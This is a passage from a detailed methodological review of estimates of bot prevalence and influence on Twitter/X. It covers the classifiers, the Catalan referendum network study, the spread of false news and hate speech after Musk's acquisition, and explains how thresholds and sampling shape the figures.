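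BotPercent's estimates of the share of bots were low for political topics. The team sampled 1,000 accounts per quarter for each of 11 topics from 2012 to 2022. Immigration and healthcare had some of the highest averages, at 6.89% and 6.66%. The share of bots seemed to rise around major events, such as the 2022 leak of the Supreme Court's draft abortion ruling. But with 1,000 accounts, chance alone can move a share of 7% by about 1.6 percentage points either way. Tan and colleagues also warn that BotPercent is more likely to label newcomers as bots, so an event that drew many people to Twitter could have raised the estimated share even if no bots had joined the discussion.

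### Accounts that discuss an event

Ng and Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University used by far the largest collection, with about 5 billion tweets from about 200 million users. They combined data on seven events between 2018 and 2021: elections in Asia, Canada's 2019 election, the American elections of 2020, the coronavirus pandemic, the ReOpen America campaign against pandemic restrictions, and the films *Black Panther* and *Captain Marvel*. On average, 21.9% of the accounts in each event were bots, and the share reached 43% for the American elections.

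Their classifier, BotHunter, uses tiers of random forests, each using more data about an account than the one before. It gives each account a score between 0 and 1, and Ng and Carley counted accounts scoring above 0.7 as bots. They took this threshold from an earlier study that had looked for a threshold with stable results over time. Many studies use 0.5, which would have produced a higher share here. The 21.9% is the fraction of accounts above the threshold, with no correction for misclassified accounts.

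The 200 million users make the average look more general than it is, because nearly all of them come from one event, the coronavirus pandemic. Ng and Carley mention that a 2% sample of the coronavirus users contained 4.6 million accounts, which implies 230 million in total. The American elections had about 1 million. If the average weights each event equally, the six events other than the American elections averaged about 18%.

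In a summary for the university, Ng recommends about 20% bots as the baseline for an event, and a higher share would suggest that bot operators have taken an interest in it. Ng also describes the figure as consistent with Musk's claim that about 20% of Twitter's users were bots. But accounts that post about an event differ from Twitter accounts in general in several ways that raise the share of bots among them.

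Most users post nothing on a given day, so they can't appear in the collection. Similarweb's calculation may be flawed as a measure of content, but it shows how much this can raise the share of bots. If 5 of every 100 daily users are bots that all post, and 19 are humans who post, then bots are about 21% of the accounts that post that day. An estimate that about 20% of accounts in public discussions are bots is therefore compatible with bots being under 5% of daily users.

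Frequent posters are also overrepresented, as in any sample of posts. Suppose one post in a thousand mentions the event, whoever writes it. Over 30 days, a human who posts once a day has a 3% chance of mentioning it at least once, while a bot that posts 20 times a day has a 45% chance. If such bots were 5% of the accounts posting, they would make up nearly half of the accounts in the collection, even if their operators had no interest in the event.

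Data collected over a long period also includes bots that replaced suspended ones. Imagine a discussion that always has 950 humans and 50 bots, where Twitter suspends each bot after a month and the operator opens a new one. After a year, the collection contains the same 950 humans but 600 bots, or 39% of accounts, although bots never exceeded 5% at any one time. Some operators also target popular events. Ng and Carley want to detect this targeting, but a high share of bots could come from any of these causes.

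The classifier's errors could explain much of the rest. BotHunter gave a similar figure, about 20%, when researchers used it on data from 2023 to 2025, and Ng and Carley take this as a sign that it still works. But a classifier that mislabels 18% of humans will label about 18% of accounts as bots even in a discussion without bots. If false positives made up most of the count, that would also explain why the result was stable across discussions of superhero films, a pandemic and elections in several countries. The 43% for the American elections is harder to explain this way, unless that discussion attracted many more of the people BotHunter mislabels.

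BotHunter may also miss bots that use language models. Ng and Carley had three small models write 20 tweets each about the coronavirus. BotHunter gave them an average score of 0.69, just under its threshold for a bot, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it would classify roughly half of such accounts as human. Sixty tweets are too few for a reliable error rate, but the result suggests that the number of bots could be growing even if BotHunter's estimate stays at 20%.

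Other studies of particular discussions have found similar or higher shares. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* classified 22% of 45,590 accounts as social bots. In one Japanese discussion, *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023) classified 28.9% of 49,467 accounts as bots and attributed 37.1% of the tweets to them. Both samples include only accounts that posted about a topic, so the same caution applies.

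### Commercial estimates

Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells fake-account detection, has published at least three figures. In May 2022 it told Musk on Twitter that the number he was looking for was 13.7%, CBS News reported. Its later study for Musk's side put spam and bot accounts at 11% of Twitter's total user base, with roughly 80% confidence, according to KVIA. Cyabra said it couldn't estimate their share of mDAU. It later found that roughly 20% of the accounts interacting with five of Musk's election posts were bots, according to GZERO's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*.

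These figures are hard to use because the reports describe Cyabra's method only in general terms. Its software looks for patterns of behaviour that don't seem human, but an outsider would also need to know how Cyabra chose the accounts, where it set the threshold and how often it mislabels people. The 80% confidence is hard to interpret without a range, because being 80% sure that the share is between 10% and 12% is very different from being 80% sure that it is between 5% and 20%. The 11% figure was for all users and the 20% figure was for accounts that reacted to one very prominent man, so the difference doesn't show that bots became more common.

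CounterAction, an analysis firm that worked with Ferrara for Musk's side, estimated that spam accounts made up 10% to 14.2% of mDAU, depending on how the rate was measured. According to CBS News, the firm used a "firehose" of internal data that Twitter had given Musk and said that data Twitter withheld would probably show a higher rate. This estimate is easier to compare with Twitter's own because both are shares of mDAU.

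### Which disagreements remain

The table groups the estimates by what they measure.

| Population | Source | Method | Bots or spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users (mDAU) | Twitter | Staff reviewed a random sample | under 5% |
| Daily users (mDAU), US | Similarweb | Panel of known humans | consistent with under 5% |
| Daily users (mDAU) | CounterAction | Internal Twitter data given to Musk | 10–14.2% |
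| All users | Cyabra | Not published in detail | 11% |
| English-language accounts tweeting about daily | Varol and colleagues | Botometer, best-fitting threshold | 9–15% |
| Accounts discussing seven events | Ng and Carley | BotHunter, 0.7 | 21.9% on average |
| Accounts discussing immigration or healthcare | Tan and colleagues | BotPercent, 50% | about 7% |
| Accounts reacting to Musk's polls | Tan and colleagues | BotPercent, 50% | 8–14% |
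| Accounts reacting to Musk's election posts | Cyabra | Not published in detail | about 20% |
| Links to popular sites | Pew Research Center | Botometer, 0.43 | 66% |
| US posts | Similarweb | Calculated from Twitter's 5% | 20.8–29.2% |
| Posts, mostly about politics or Covid-19 | Ferrara | Survey of earlier studies | 18–30% |

Counting users who don't post removes most of the apparent conflict between Twitter's figure and that of Varol and colleagues. If 19 in 100 daily users are humans who post, and bots make up 9% to 15% of posting accounts, there are only about 2 to 3 bots per 100 daily users. The conversion is rough, because the two populations come from different years and the earlier one also includes API bots that Twitter leaves out of mDAU. Even so, both estimates could be right. The same adjustment brings Ng and Carley's average close to the upper limit of Twitter's estimate.

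Pew's 66% figure for links is also compatible with bots making up much smaller shares of accounts and of all posts. *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* found that bots tend to post more links than humans do, so their share of links should be higher than their share of all posts.

Twitter and CounterAction both estimated spam among mDAU, but CounterAction's figure is at least twice as high. Both had a stake in the answer, though Twitter's reviewers had the advantage of seeing private account data. Filippo Menczer, who also worked on the 2017 estimate and whom Twitter consulted in 2022, told CBS News that precise counts were "almost impossible". He guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed".

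Estimates for political discussions also differ widely. BotPercent found about 7% bots in the topics with some of the highest shares, while BotHunter found 43% in discussion of the American elections. An election may attract more bots than a long-running issue such as healthcare, and Tan and colleagues took small samples from each quarter instead of one large collection. The two classifiers also differ in training data and threshold. Running both on the same accounts would show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

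Published estimates of the share of bots among accounts that react to Musk rose from between 8% and 14% in 2022 to about 20% in Cyabra's later analysis. There may have been more bots, but the change of method or the choice of posts could equally explain the rise. Telling which is right would require Cyabra's error rates.

None of these estimates measures the whole platform in 2026. The most recent data behind them come from BotHunter's use between 2023 and 2025, and cover only particular discussions. Newer research often has no way to identify individual bots. For example, *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (Akimitsu and Hounyo, 2026) studied Twitter posts about companies listed in the United States using a data vendor's totals, without access to the accounts. It estimated the share of accounts that post about the same stock more than once a day. Among the stocks with the most trading by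 well-informed investors, the share was 14.5% for American companies and 17.0% for foreign ones. These accounts include human specialists as well as bots, and the vendor's totals don't distinguish between them.

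## Network studies of bots in political events

Many researchers who count bots during elections and protests also map who retweets, mentions and replies to whom, and use this network to judge the bots' influence. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) reached one of the more alarming conclusions, based on tweets about the 2017 referendum on Catalan independence. Its data show whom the bots interacted with but not what anyone saw, so they can't support the title's claim about exposure.

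### Bots in the Catalan referendum

The referendum was held on 1 October 2017 as an act of civil disobedience, and there was police violence that day. From 22 September to 3 October, Stella and colleagues collected tweets containing any of a short list of words and hashtags, such as #Catalonia, #votarem ("we will vote") and #1O. Their abstract reports nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users, but their methods section reports about 3.6 million posts by 523,000 users.

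Stella and colleagues didn't use Botometer, because Twitter's limits on data requests made it too slow for so many accounts and because it couldn't score suspended accounts. They explain this in a supplement that seems to borrow from an earlier project, since it mentions over 2 million users and the accounts involved in MacronLeaks, a leak during the French presidential election that May. Their classifier also came from Ferrara's study of that election. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies ten facts about an account's profile by learned weights, adds the results and labels the account a bot if the total is high enough.

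The classifier labelled nearly a third of users as bots. On older collections of labelled accounts, it had caught 99% of bots and mislabelled 12% of humans. With those error rates, a measured share of 33% means a true share of about 24%, and more than a quarter of the accounts labelled as bots would be human. If it instead mislabelled 20% of the people discussing Catalonia, the true share would be about 16%, and half the accounts labelled as bots would be human. The team looked through random samples of the labels as a check, but the article gives no error rate from this.

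Accounts labelled as bots made up nearly a third of users and wrote 23.6% of the posts. The average one posted only about 60% as much as the average human, which doesn't suggest mass automated posting. Bots wrote 38.8% of the replies, but there were few replies overall. Of all interactions, 76% were from humans to humans and 19% were from bots to humans. About 74% of the bot-to-human interactions were retweets, 25% were mentions and only about 1% were replies.

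### Two camps and their most connected members

To find the political camps, Stella and colleagues kept only strong ties, where one user had retweeted another at least once and had also mentioned or replied to them. This left a core of about 12,000 users and 16,000 links. The results about the two camps therefore describe only about 2% of the users in the collection, who were unusually engaged.

They then split the core so that few links ran between the two halves. The method gives each account *i* a number *x*ᵢ and makes the sum of

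(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

over all linked pairs as small as possible, which pushes linked accounts towards similar numbers. Two conditions, that the numbers average zero and that their squares add up to 1, stop every account from getting the same number. The resulting list is called the Fiedler vector. Accounts with positive numbers form one group and those with negative numbers the other.

Each group had about 6,300 users. Bots made up 18% of the first and 12% of the second. The first group's hashtags showed that it supported independence. Stella and colleagues concluded that the second group opposed it, partly because their analysis had found only two groups. But their analysis split accounts by whether a number was positive or negative, which always produces two groups, even if there are really three or four.

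Stella and colleagues measured how central each account was using PageRank, which Google developed to rank websites. Imagine someone who moves from account to account by following links at random, but 15% of the time jumps to any account in the network instead. An account's PageRank is the share of time this person spends there. Humans scored 1.8 times as high as bots on average, so the researchers describe the bots as acting from the edge of the network.

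They also argue that the bots strategically targeted influential people. The humans who received the most links from bots tended to be those who received the most from other humans. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.62, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely. The correlation disappeared when they rewired the network at random, so chance doesn't explain it.

A simpler explanation is that bots and humans both retweeted whoever was popular. A link from a bot to a human usually means that the bot retweeted that person, so a program that retweets every popular post with #1O would produce this correlation without anyone choosing targets. Humans also linked mostly to the best-connected bots, with an even higher correlation of 0.75, which doesn't suggest that the humans had a strategy.

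### What the bots' posts were like

Stella and colleagues used software to score the sentiment of the posts. Interactions between humans were positive on average in the days before the vote, turned sharply negative on 1 October and then moved back towards neutral. Bots' interactions with humans followed the same pattern, while their interactions with other bots stayed close to neutral. Within the core, human-to-human and bot-to-human interactions were negative among supporters of independence and positive in the other camp.

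Bots' interactions with humans probably matched each camp's tone because most were retweets of that camp's members. Stella and colleagues also had people read 2,413 tweets and found that bots mainly promoted headlines from well-connected news accounts. Headlines about police violence can be negative without being inflammatory.

The hashtag analysis is better evidence that bots added something of their own. For each camp, the team built a network that linked two hashtags if they appeared in the same tweet. The network for supporters of independence had 8,451 hashtags and 29,694 links, and the other camp's had 7,107 and 23,644. The team then looked for hashtags that were central in one network and marginal in the other. In the supporters' network, words for freedom and independence appeared alongside words for fighting, dictatorship, shame on the Spanish government and police violence, combinations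 that were missing from the other camp's network.

The article is inconsistent about who made these links. The main text attributes the negative ones exclusively to bots, but a figure caption does so only for the links around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") and attributes the others to both humans and bots. The caption is probably the safer version because it is more specific.

Even that narrower finding is hard to weigh, because the article doesn't report how many accounts or tweets it was based on. The classifier labelled roughly 18% of the camp's accounts as bots, so if only one account had linked two particular hashtags, there would be about an 18% chance that it was labelled a bot. Among nearly 30,000 links, some would appear only in bots' posts by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for a whole cluster of hostile hashtags that no account labelled human used. That cluster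 is the study's best evidence that bots introduced hostile material instead of repeating it.

### Did the bots increase exposure?

Who sees a post depends on the type of interaction. Chengcheng Shao and colleagues at Indiana University explain in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* that a retweet goes to the followers of the account that makes it, while a reply mainly reaches the person it answers. The table applies this to the Catalan interactions, using percentages calculated from the figures above.

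| Interaction | Share of all interactions | Who may see something new |
|---|---|---|
| Bot retweets a human | 14% | The bot's followers |
| Bot mentions a human | 5% | That person and some of the bot's followers |
| Bot replies to a human | about 0.2% | That person and readers of the thread |
| Human retweets, mentions or replies to a bot | 2–3% | Mainly the human's followers |

Most of what Stella and colleagues describe as bots targeting humans is in the first row. When a bot retweets a person's post, that person has already seen it because they wrote it. The retweet increases other people's exposure only if the bot has human followers who see it and wouldn't otherwise have seen the post. The study doesn't report how many human followers the bots had.

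At most 3% of interactions ran from humans to bots, so people also rarely passed on what the bots posted. *Brexit and bots* found something similar around the 2019 UK election. Bots were about 2% of users for most of the period and 11% on election day, but they wrote only 0.72% of the posts that ordinary, unverified humans retweeted. Another 3.45% came from accounts that Twitter later suspended. More than 90% of the bots' retweets were of posts by humans.

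Any claim that bots increased exposure also needs an estimate of what people would have seen without them. Suppose supporters of independence would have had 1,000 views of posts about the referendum, 600 of them negative, and bots add 200 views with the same mix. Negative views rise from 600 to 720 but remain 60% of the total. If people read a fixed number of posts and the bots' retweets displace others with the same mix, negative views don't rise at all. The same reasoning applies to the claim that bots increased the other camp's exposure to positive posts.

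By retweeting a post, bots could also push it into the feeds of people who don't follow them, if Twitter's software promotes posts that get many retweets. Interaction data don't show how often this happens, so the bots' true effect could be larger or smaller than their follower counts suggest.

Post counts are a poor substitute for view counts, even among bots in a single campaign. In *Just in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of automated spam on X that advertised illegal material, bots less than a week old published 24,954 posts, which got 2.11 million views. Bots more than a year old published about eight times as many posts (197,680) but got only slightly more views (2.21 million). Posts by the new accounts averaged about 85 views each, compared with 11 for posts by the older ones.

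Other researchers estimate exposure by adding up bots' followers. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that the bots in that debate had a large combined following. Combined followers are a closer measure of exposure than retweets, but the total counts someone who follows ten bots ten times and includes followers who never see the posts. The bots generally used less toxic language than humans but shared lower-quality news.

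A better method is to record what appears in people's feeds. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) did this around the 2022 US midterm elections. Election posts made up 27.7% of the feed for left-leaning accounts, 31.4% for right-leaning accounts and 14.6% for accounts that followed a politically neutral mix. Labelling the accounts behind those posts as bots or humans would show the bots' share of each feed, but measuring how much the bots added would also require a comparison without them.

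The Catalan study supports the more modest claim that accounts resembling bots were active in both camps, mostly repeated popular people and news outlets, and therefore mirrored each camp's mood. They may have increased exposure to negative content, but nobody can tell whether the increase was large enough to notice.

Even the finding about tone may depend on the threshold. *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets about Brazilian politics from August 2018 to June 2022. With BotometerLite thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the average sentiment of bots' posts varied less over time than that of humans' posts. At 0.9, it varied more. Bal and Pacheco suggest that these high-scoring bots may have been more provocative. But a stricter threshold leaves fewer accounts, and so fewer posts to average. Averages of fewer posts vary more by chance, so the swings could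 be noise.

### Verified accounts drew more attention

*Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021) compared about 630,000 users who had tweeted about the referendum with about 880,000 who had tweeted about France's Yellow Vest protests in late 2018. A new classifier labelled about 4 in 10 accounts as unverified bots, compared with nearly a third in De Domenico's study of the same referendum three years earlier.

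They put bot-like accounts that Twitter had verified in a separate group called "media". This group included news organisations, journalists and public figures, and made up less than 1% of users in each event (2,958 accounts in the Catalan data). To test whether a group got more retweets than its size would predict, they shuffled the labels among accounts many times and compared the real totals with the shuffled ones. Media accounts got far more retweets than expected, and the accounts labelled human got fewer. Bots retweeted others more than expected but didn't get significantly more retweets in return.

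The pattern was similar after they adjusted for how many followers an account had, how many accounts it followed and how often it retweeted. Media accounts were much more central than the rest, and bots were only slightly more central than humans. Individual posts by bots also got more retweets than posts by humans. The centrality result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that humans were 1.8 times as central as bots, but the two studies used different classifiers, networks and measures of centrality, and the earlier one looked only at the small core of strong ties.

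The media accounts were ones that the classifier labeled bot-like, so the title can mislead by suggesting that people drew more attention than software. If González-Bailón and De Domenico had left these accounts among the bots, some of the most influential "bots" in the data would have been newspapers. Any study that doesn't separate media accounts from other bot-like accounts risks mistaking ordinary news for manipulation.

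They also tested whether bots had changed which news outlets people encountered. The outlets with the most retweets in these discussions were often not those with large audiences on the web. Outlets that did better on Twitter than on the web were retweeted by more bots, but also by more humans, so the number of bots alone could not show that bots had lifted them. Bots' share of the accounts retweeting an outlet was not related to how much better it did on Twitter.

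This is good evidence that bots didn't dominate either discussion, but it doesn't show that few people saw their posts. There were so few media accounts that they wrote only a small fraction of the posts and got a small fraction of all retweets. Bots were far more numerous and interacted with more humans. González-Bailón and De Domenico acknowledge that some groups of users may have seen a lot of bot content. They also warn that their classifier may be less accurate on accounts unlike those it was trained on, and that their data can't show any effect on opinions.

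### Do bots explain the spread of false news?

From May 2016 to March 2017, Shao and colleagues collected all 13.6 million tweets that linked to 389,569 articles from 120 websites known for false or misleading stories. They judged the websites rather than each article, but when they checked a sample of the articles, fewer than 15% were accurate. For comparison, they also collected 1.1 million tweets linking to fact-checks.

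They then ran Botometer on a random sample of accounts that had shared at least one link to these websites.

| | Total in sample | From likely bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 915 | 54 | 6% |
| Tweets linking to low-credibility articles | 11,656 | 3,587 | 31% |
| Tweets linking to fact-checks | 598 | 4 | 0.7% |

Among the accounts that shared the most links, 33% were likely bots. The detection tool could inflate this figure if it mislabelled people who post a lot as bots. Shao and colleagues checked for this in 11,190 other accounts and found no correlation between how much an account posted and its bot score. Mislabelling is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, although the check used accounts' total activity rather than how often they shared political links.

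The difference between 31% and 0.7% doesn't show that bots were more likely to spread false stories than true ones, because fact-checks are not typical of true stories. The 31% also looks less remarkable beside Pew's estimate that bots posted 66% of links to popular websites, although the two studies used different populations and thresholds.

Shao and colleagues also examined the 1,000 most viral stories and found that bots were especially common among accounts that shared a story within seconds of its first appearance on Twitter. They suggest that this early activity exposed many people to the stories and helped them go viral. However, a program that posts every new article from a website will always be among the first to share it, even if nobody sees its posts. Showing that the early bots mattered would require comparing similar stories that did and didn't get early support from bots.

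The more bots tweeted an article, the more humans did too, and the number of human tweets grew faster than the number of bot tweets. For example, an article with 10 bot tweets might have 20 human tweets, while one with 100 bot tweets might have 1,000. Shao and colleagues interpret this pattern as amplification, with each bot tweet setting off more human ones. It could equally arise because people share sensational stories for their own reasons, which would make bot tweets a smaller share of the total.

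People retweeted links to these articles from bots as readily as from other humans, which is more direct evidence that they engaged with what bots shared. The accounts with the highest bot scores also tended to mention users with many followers. One mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false story about millions of illegal votes. These mentions fit deliberate targeting better than the Catalan retweets do, because mentioning someone puts a message in front of them.

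Shao and colleagues simulated removing accounts from a network of 630,368 that had spread these links before the 2016 election. Removing the most influential accounts, which were unlikely to be bots, reduced the spread most. Removing the accounts with the highest bot scores first was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles, but it worked well for reducing retweets only after more than 10% of accounts were gone. If about 6% of this network were likely bots, as in the random sample, the simulation had by then removed them all and was removing likely humans. The simulation also assumed that nobody else would have shared the articles lost when accounts were removed.

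Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The spread of true and false news online*. They studied about 126,000 cascades (chains of retweets that start from one tweet) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving about 3 million people. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on whether the stories were true. False stories spread farther and faster than true ones. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people, and false ones were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after adjusting for the age, activity and following of the account that posted them. The figure for reach counts people who tweeted or retweeted a story and doesn't count people who only saw it.

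Vosoughi and colleagues removed the accounts that an early version of Botometer had labelled as bots and still found that false news spread farther and faster than true news. The result held when they put the bots back, removed every cascade that a bot had started, used a second detector, or varied the threshold for labelling an account a bot. Bots sped up true and false news by about the same amount. Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that false news spreads faster because humans are more likely to share it.

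Bots can do harm by increasing how much false news people see, even if they amplify true and false stories equally. Suppose that without bots a true story gets 1,000 retweets and a false one gets 1,700. If bots increase both by 20%, the totals become 1,200 and 2,040. The false story still gets 70% more retweets than the true one, so bots don't explain its advantage, but they have added 340 retweets of a falsehood.

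Shao and colleagues say the two studies don't contradict each other. Theirs covered everything from unreliable websites, most of it not fact-checked, while Vosoughi and colleagues studied individual stories that fact-checkers had chosen. Shao and colleagues add that the other study didn't consider bots that reshare links first posted by humans. This seems inconsistent with Vosoughi and colleagues' statement that they removed all bots, not just those that had started cascades, before their main analysis.

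The more serious problem with removing bots is that the test depends on the detector's accuracy. If a detector picked accounts at random, the gap between true and false news would also remain after removing them. Using two detectors and several thresholds helps, but both detectors could miss the same well-disguised bots. The result is still strong evidence that the bots researchers could detect weren't the main reason false news spread farther. But those bots could have posted a large share of links to unreliable websites, as Shao and colleagues found.

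### Before and after a protest

The studies above mostly describe an event while it was happening. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, followed the same users before, during and after the peak of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests (7 and 8 June). They asked whether users who had more contact with bots during the peak had less closely connected networks afterwards.

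They studied a core of 92,078 users, each of whom had retweet links to at least two others in the core. They labelled 55% of these users as bots, or 42% with their strictest threshold. That is a difference of about 12,000 accounts, though they call the share insensitive to the threshold. In the Catalan core, only about 15% of users were bots. The two studies defined the core differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the events and how much from the methods.

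Li and colleagues measured clustering for 3,291 people who were active throughout. Clustering is how often two of a person's human contacts are also linked to each other. Between June and September, it tended to fall more for people whose contacts had more retweet links with bots at the peak. Communities with more links between bots and humans also lost more of the links between their human members. These patterns held at three thresholds and after adjusting for how connected people had been before the protests. The losses were concentrated among the movement's supporters.

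Li and colleagues describe contact with bots as exposure, but they again measured it by retweets, not views. Their comparison over time improves on a single snapshot because it shows that contact with bots came before the loss of links, but it doesn't show that the bots caused the loss. People whose contacts were most involved in the protests probably had more links to everyone, including bots, and more activity to lose when attention to the protests faded. Adjusting for the period before the protests may not remove this difference, because some people became active only at the peak.

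Misclassifying people as bots could produce the same pattern. If many of the supposed bots were people, a user with many human contacts outside their usual circle would appear to have had heavy contact with bots. Those contacts might end after the protest for ordinary reasons. Clustering across the whole human network barely changed, from 0.029 at the peak to 0.030 afterwards, so any damage was limited to particular parts of it.

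## How much hateful, false and spam content bots post

The network studies examined what bots did in a political event. Other researchers start with harmful posts and try to identify who wrote them. Their findings cover only parts of the platform and vary greatly with the kind of harm. Accounts that seemed automated wrote almost every post in one illegal advertising campaign and about a fifth of the posts in a sample of religious hatred in Arabic, but they made up less than 1% of the accounts that copied false claims in India.

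### How researchers find harmful posts

Hateful posts are so rare that random samples contain few of them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a copy of every public tweet posted over 24 hours in September 2022, and three native speakers read each one. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful, meaning that they attacked people for their race, religion, gender or another protected characteristic. In English, the figure was 0.19%.

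Researchers can find hateful posts with less work by collecting every post that contains a slur from a word list, but this also picks up people objecting to the word or using it about themselves. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) read 100 posts that their list had caught and judged only 44 clearly harmful. They then ran the posts through Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how hostile a text is, and kept those with a toxicity score of at least 0.7 and little sexual content. In a new sample of 100 of these posts, 91 were harmful.

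Hate-detection software does much worse without a word list. Tonneau and colleagues tested popular hate detectors on their hand-labelled tweets, and the best one for English had an average precision of 0.11, so only about 11% of the tweets it flagged were hateful, averaged over different thresholds. The most common mistake was flagging tweets that were crude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. In a comparison group of users whose hand-labelled tweet was neutral, the software flagged about 11% of their other tweets as hateful, dozens of times the rate human readers found across the platform.

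Human readers also disagree about what is hateful. When they had to choose between hateful, offensive and neutral, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.50, only slightly higher than that of the volunteers who labelled bots for Botometer.

Word lists also miss hate in ordinary or coded language. Using a word list, Hickey and colleagues estimate that there were about 2,200 hateful posts a week in English, or about 300 a day, before Musk bought Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply very roughly 95,000 a day. Most of the gap is probably hate that contains none of the listed words, so a word list can track the use of slurs but not the total amount of hate.

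### How the two kinds of error combine

A study of who writes harmful posts has to classify each post and then the account that wrote it, and mistakes in the first step affect the second. Suppose bots write 5% of hateful posts but 20% of the posts that a filter wrongly flags, such as pornography ads that contain a word on the filter's list. Suppose also that the bot classifier catches 80% of the bots' posts. These numbers are invented, but the filter's precision comes from Hickey and colleagues' two checks.

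| | Word list only (44% harmful) | Word list and software (91% harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Bots' true share of hateful posts | 5% | 5% |
| Bots' true share of flagged posts | 13% | 6% |
| Measured share, if 10% of humans' flagged posts come from mislabelled people | 19% | 14% |
| Measured share, if 30% do | 37% | 33% |

The better filter helps, but errors in classifying accounts matter more. The case in the last row could well occur, because hostile wording can raise a person's bot score.

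Kramer, Greve and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in *Unmasking Superspreaders*. They used Botometer X, the latest version of the tool, to find bots among accounts that spread Covid-19 conspiracy theories in 2020, and concluded that the bots wrote more simply than the most influential human spreaders. They acknowledge that Botometer looks at language, so part of the difference could come from how it identifies bots. They add that it also uses many other features, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

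Their way of choosing accounts may also have included some by mistake. An account stayed in the data if a language model rated at least one of its posts more than 90% likely to endorse a conspiracy theory. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of innocent posts, someone with 10 such posts would have about a 10% chance of being wrongly included, and someone with 200 would have an 87% chance. Accounts that post often would be the most likely to be wrongly included, and a bot detector may also be more likely to mislabel them.

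### Hate speech before and after Musk's purchase

Hickey and colleagues studied English-language posts from January 2022 to 9 June 2023, which includes all of Musk's time as chief executive. They sampled a few five-minute periods a day and scaled the results to estimate weekly totals. The hate sample contained only about 3,000 posts, or roughly 40 a week. As a baseline, they collected posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell".

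| Estimated weekly average | Before purchase | After purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes on baseline posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |
| Reposts of hateful posts | 428 | 627 | not significant |

The article gives the rise in baseline likes as 4% in one place and 24% in another, and its weekly averages imply the 32% in the table. Likes on hateful posts rose by more than any of these figures. Most of that rise came from growth in the number of hateful posts, since likes per hateful post rose only 13%, from 2.4 to 2.7. Likes per baseline post rose 7%.

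The increase in hate began shortly before Musk bought the platform, so his later changes can't explain all of it. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users may have expected looser moderation. The biggest spike, in April 2023, came during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman. Leaving out the worst week reduces the overall increase to 44%. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by 260%, compared with 42% for racist slurs and 30% for homophobic ones. But the transphobic figure started from an estimated 115 posts a week, based on about two a week in the sample.

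Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the purchase, so they used likes and reposts to gauge how many people saw hateful posts. They checked both measures against views on posts from 2023. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank posts in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated, was 0.61 between likes and views and 0.37 between reposts and views. Likes are therefore a fair guide to which posts people see, but reposts are a poor one.

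This doesn't establish that views of hateful posts rose by 70%. X said it would limit the reach of such posts. If it showed them mainly to people who agreed with them, likes could have risen while views fell, and a correlation measured only after the purchase can't rule this out.

The study looked separately for inauthentic accounts in the baseline sample. Botometer X gave significantly higher bot scores to 100 random accounts from after the purchase than to 100 from before it. The researchers then drew 100 random posts from each period and scored the accounts behind them, which gives more weight to accounts that post often. This time the increase wasn't significant. The additional bots may have posted little, or the samples may have been too small to show a real increase in bots' posts. An influx of new, barely used accounts could also have raised the scores, since Botometer tends to mislabel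 those as bots.

Hickey and colleagues found no significant change in how much coordinated accounts posted, whichever of three methods they used to identify them. They looked for accounts that used the same three hashtags in the same order, reposted unusually similar material, or posted at nearly the same times. Each method flagged roughly 4,000 of the 3.1 million accounts. One method found accounts advertising World Cup betting in nonsensical English, but the largest groups found by the other two often mentioned the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and could well have included real activists. The timing method also flagged the National Basketball Association's official account.

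Posts with "cashtags", which mark a share or cryptocurrency, became less common before the purchase and much more common afterwards. Accounts that used cashtags scored 1.55 on Botometer's five-point scale, compared with 0.98 for random accounts. But many people post about cryptocurrency, and 1.55 is still near the human end of the scale.

Hate and bot scores rose over the same months, but people could have written all the extra hateful posts. The researchers report no bot scores for the accounts behind the 3,000 or so posts in the hate sample, and they looked for coordination only in the baseline. Scoring those accounts would have been a more direct test. Only 19% of posts in the hate sample were reposts, compared with 55% in the baseline, so bots that mass-repost other people's messages probably weren't the main source. Bots that write their own posts or replies could still have contributed.

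### Religious hatred in Arabic

*Hateful People or Hateful Bots?* (Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra, 2019) examined the accounts behind hateful posts. In November 2017 the researchers collected 6,000 Arabic tweets that mentioned one of six religious groups by a neutral name. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site labelled 42% of the tweets hateful. After excluding accounts that Twitter had suspended, the researchers identified 1,750 accounts with more hateful than non-hateful tweets in the collection.

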